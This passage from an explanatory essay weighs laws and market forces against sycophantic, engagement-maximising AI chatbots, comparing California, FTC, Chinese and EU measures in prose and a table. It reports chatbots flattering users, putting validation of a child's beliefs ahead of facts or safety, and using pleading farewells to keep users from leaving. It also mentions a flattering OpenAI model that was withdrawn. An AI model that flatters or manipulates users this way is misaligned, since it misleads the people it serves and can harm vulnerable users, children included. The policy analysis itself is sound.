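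These duties deal mostly with symptoms. A chatbot can still flatter users while telling them that it is an AI and suggesting a break every three hours. An earlier draft of the law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed the restriction. Another California bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of the facts or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

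In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they earn money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies must answer, but the inquiry does not require them to change anything. It may be most valuable for revealing what the companies knew, since this kind of evidence was important in the history of tobacco.

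China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. Under the draft, companies may not design such services with the aim of replacing users' social contacts or making users dependent. The services must remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and must not obstruct anyone who wants to leave. The rule against obstruction would rule out the pleading farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The ban on designing for dependence targets the incentive itself, but an aim is hard to prove. A company can also produce a flattering assistant without aiming to, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

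The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it put on its work programme for late 2026. It has considered covering addictive design, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Such a law could make every company limit features that prolong conversations, so none would lose users to rivals by complying. But legislators have mostly been thinking of social media, and a ban on endless scrolling would not stop an assistant from taking the user's side. EU legislation also usually takes years to agree and apply.

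| Measure | Main demands | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis procedures, breaks for minors | Slight, through the risk of being sued |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Information about testing and revenue | None directly |
| China's draft rules | No design for dependence, reminders, easy exit | Direct, if officials can prove the aim |
| EU's planned Digital Fairness Act | Possible limits on addictive features | Direct for those features, but not for flattery |

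A rule against sycophancy would probably have to govern testing, because no law can list the replies that count as flattery. It could require large companies to test each release for unwarranted agreement, follow up a sample of users and publish the results. Anderson and colleagues propose a similar but voluntary approach, in which companies would disclose what each mode is optimised for and whether a new version had become more affirming in the same situations.

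### Whether the market can correct the problem

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone will not fix sycophancy, because companies benefit from it even though it does harm. But there are some good reasons to be more hopeful. Ridicule forced OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model within days, and Anthropic markets Claude partly on the promise that it will not manipulate users for advertisers. Google and Facebook each found that annoying people less could benefit them in the long run.

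Business customers may exert the strongest market pressure. A model that praises faulty code or a bad plan costs its buyer money, and a large buyer can test several models before choosing. Reporting on the GPT-4o rollback, VentureBeat warned companies that flattering chatbots could lead to poor decisions and problems with regulators, and noted that analysts were advising them to demand more openness from suppliers. Some of this pressure should help ordinary users, who often get the same underlying model. Anthropic's experience suggests that reducing sycophancy in one kind of conversation can reduce it in others. But businesses that check a model's code have no reason to check its advice about marriages, and an AI company can give its consumer product a warmer manner. Competition for consumers can encourage this, as OpenAI's "Code Orange" over its safer but less popular chatbot suggests.

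Cheng's team therefore seems to be right about harm that users do not notice, while the market can correct flattery that annoys them or costs a business money. More information would help users notice some of the hidden harm, so that the market could correct it too. Sharma and colleagues suggest standard tests that compare assistants, to help people choose between them. Someone looking for advice could then see that one assistant sides with users in a quarrel twice as often as another, which no user can learn from their own conversations. Some people would still choose the more agreeable one.

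A modest risk of lawsuits, bad publicity or lost contracts could be enough to persuade a company to make its AI agree with users slightly less, because a small reduction would probably lower user approval only a little. A large reduction would drive away more users, and a company would be more likely to accept that if its competitors had to make the same change.
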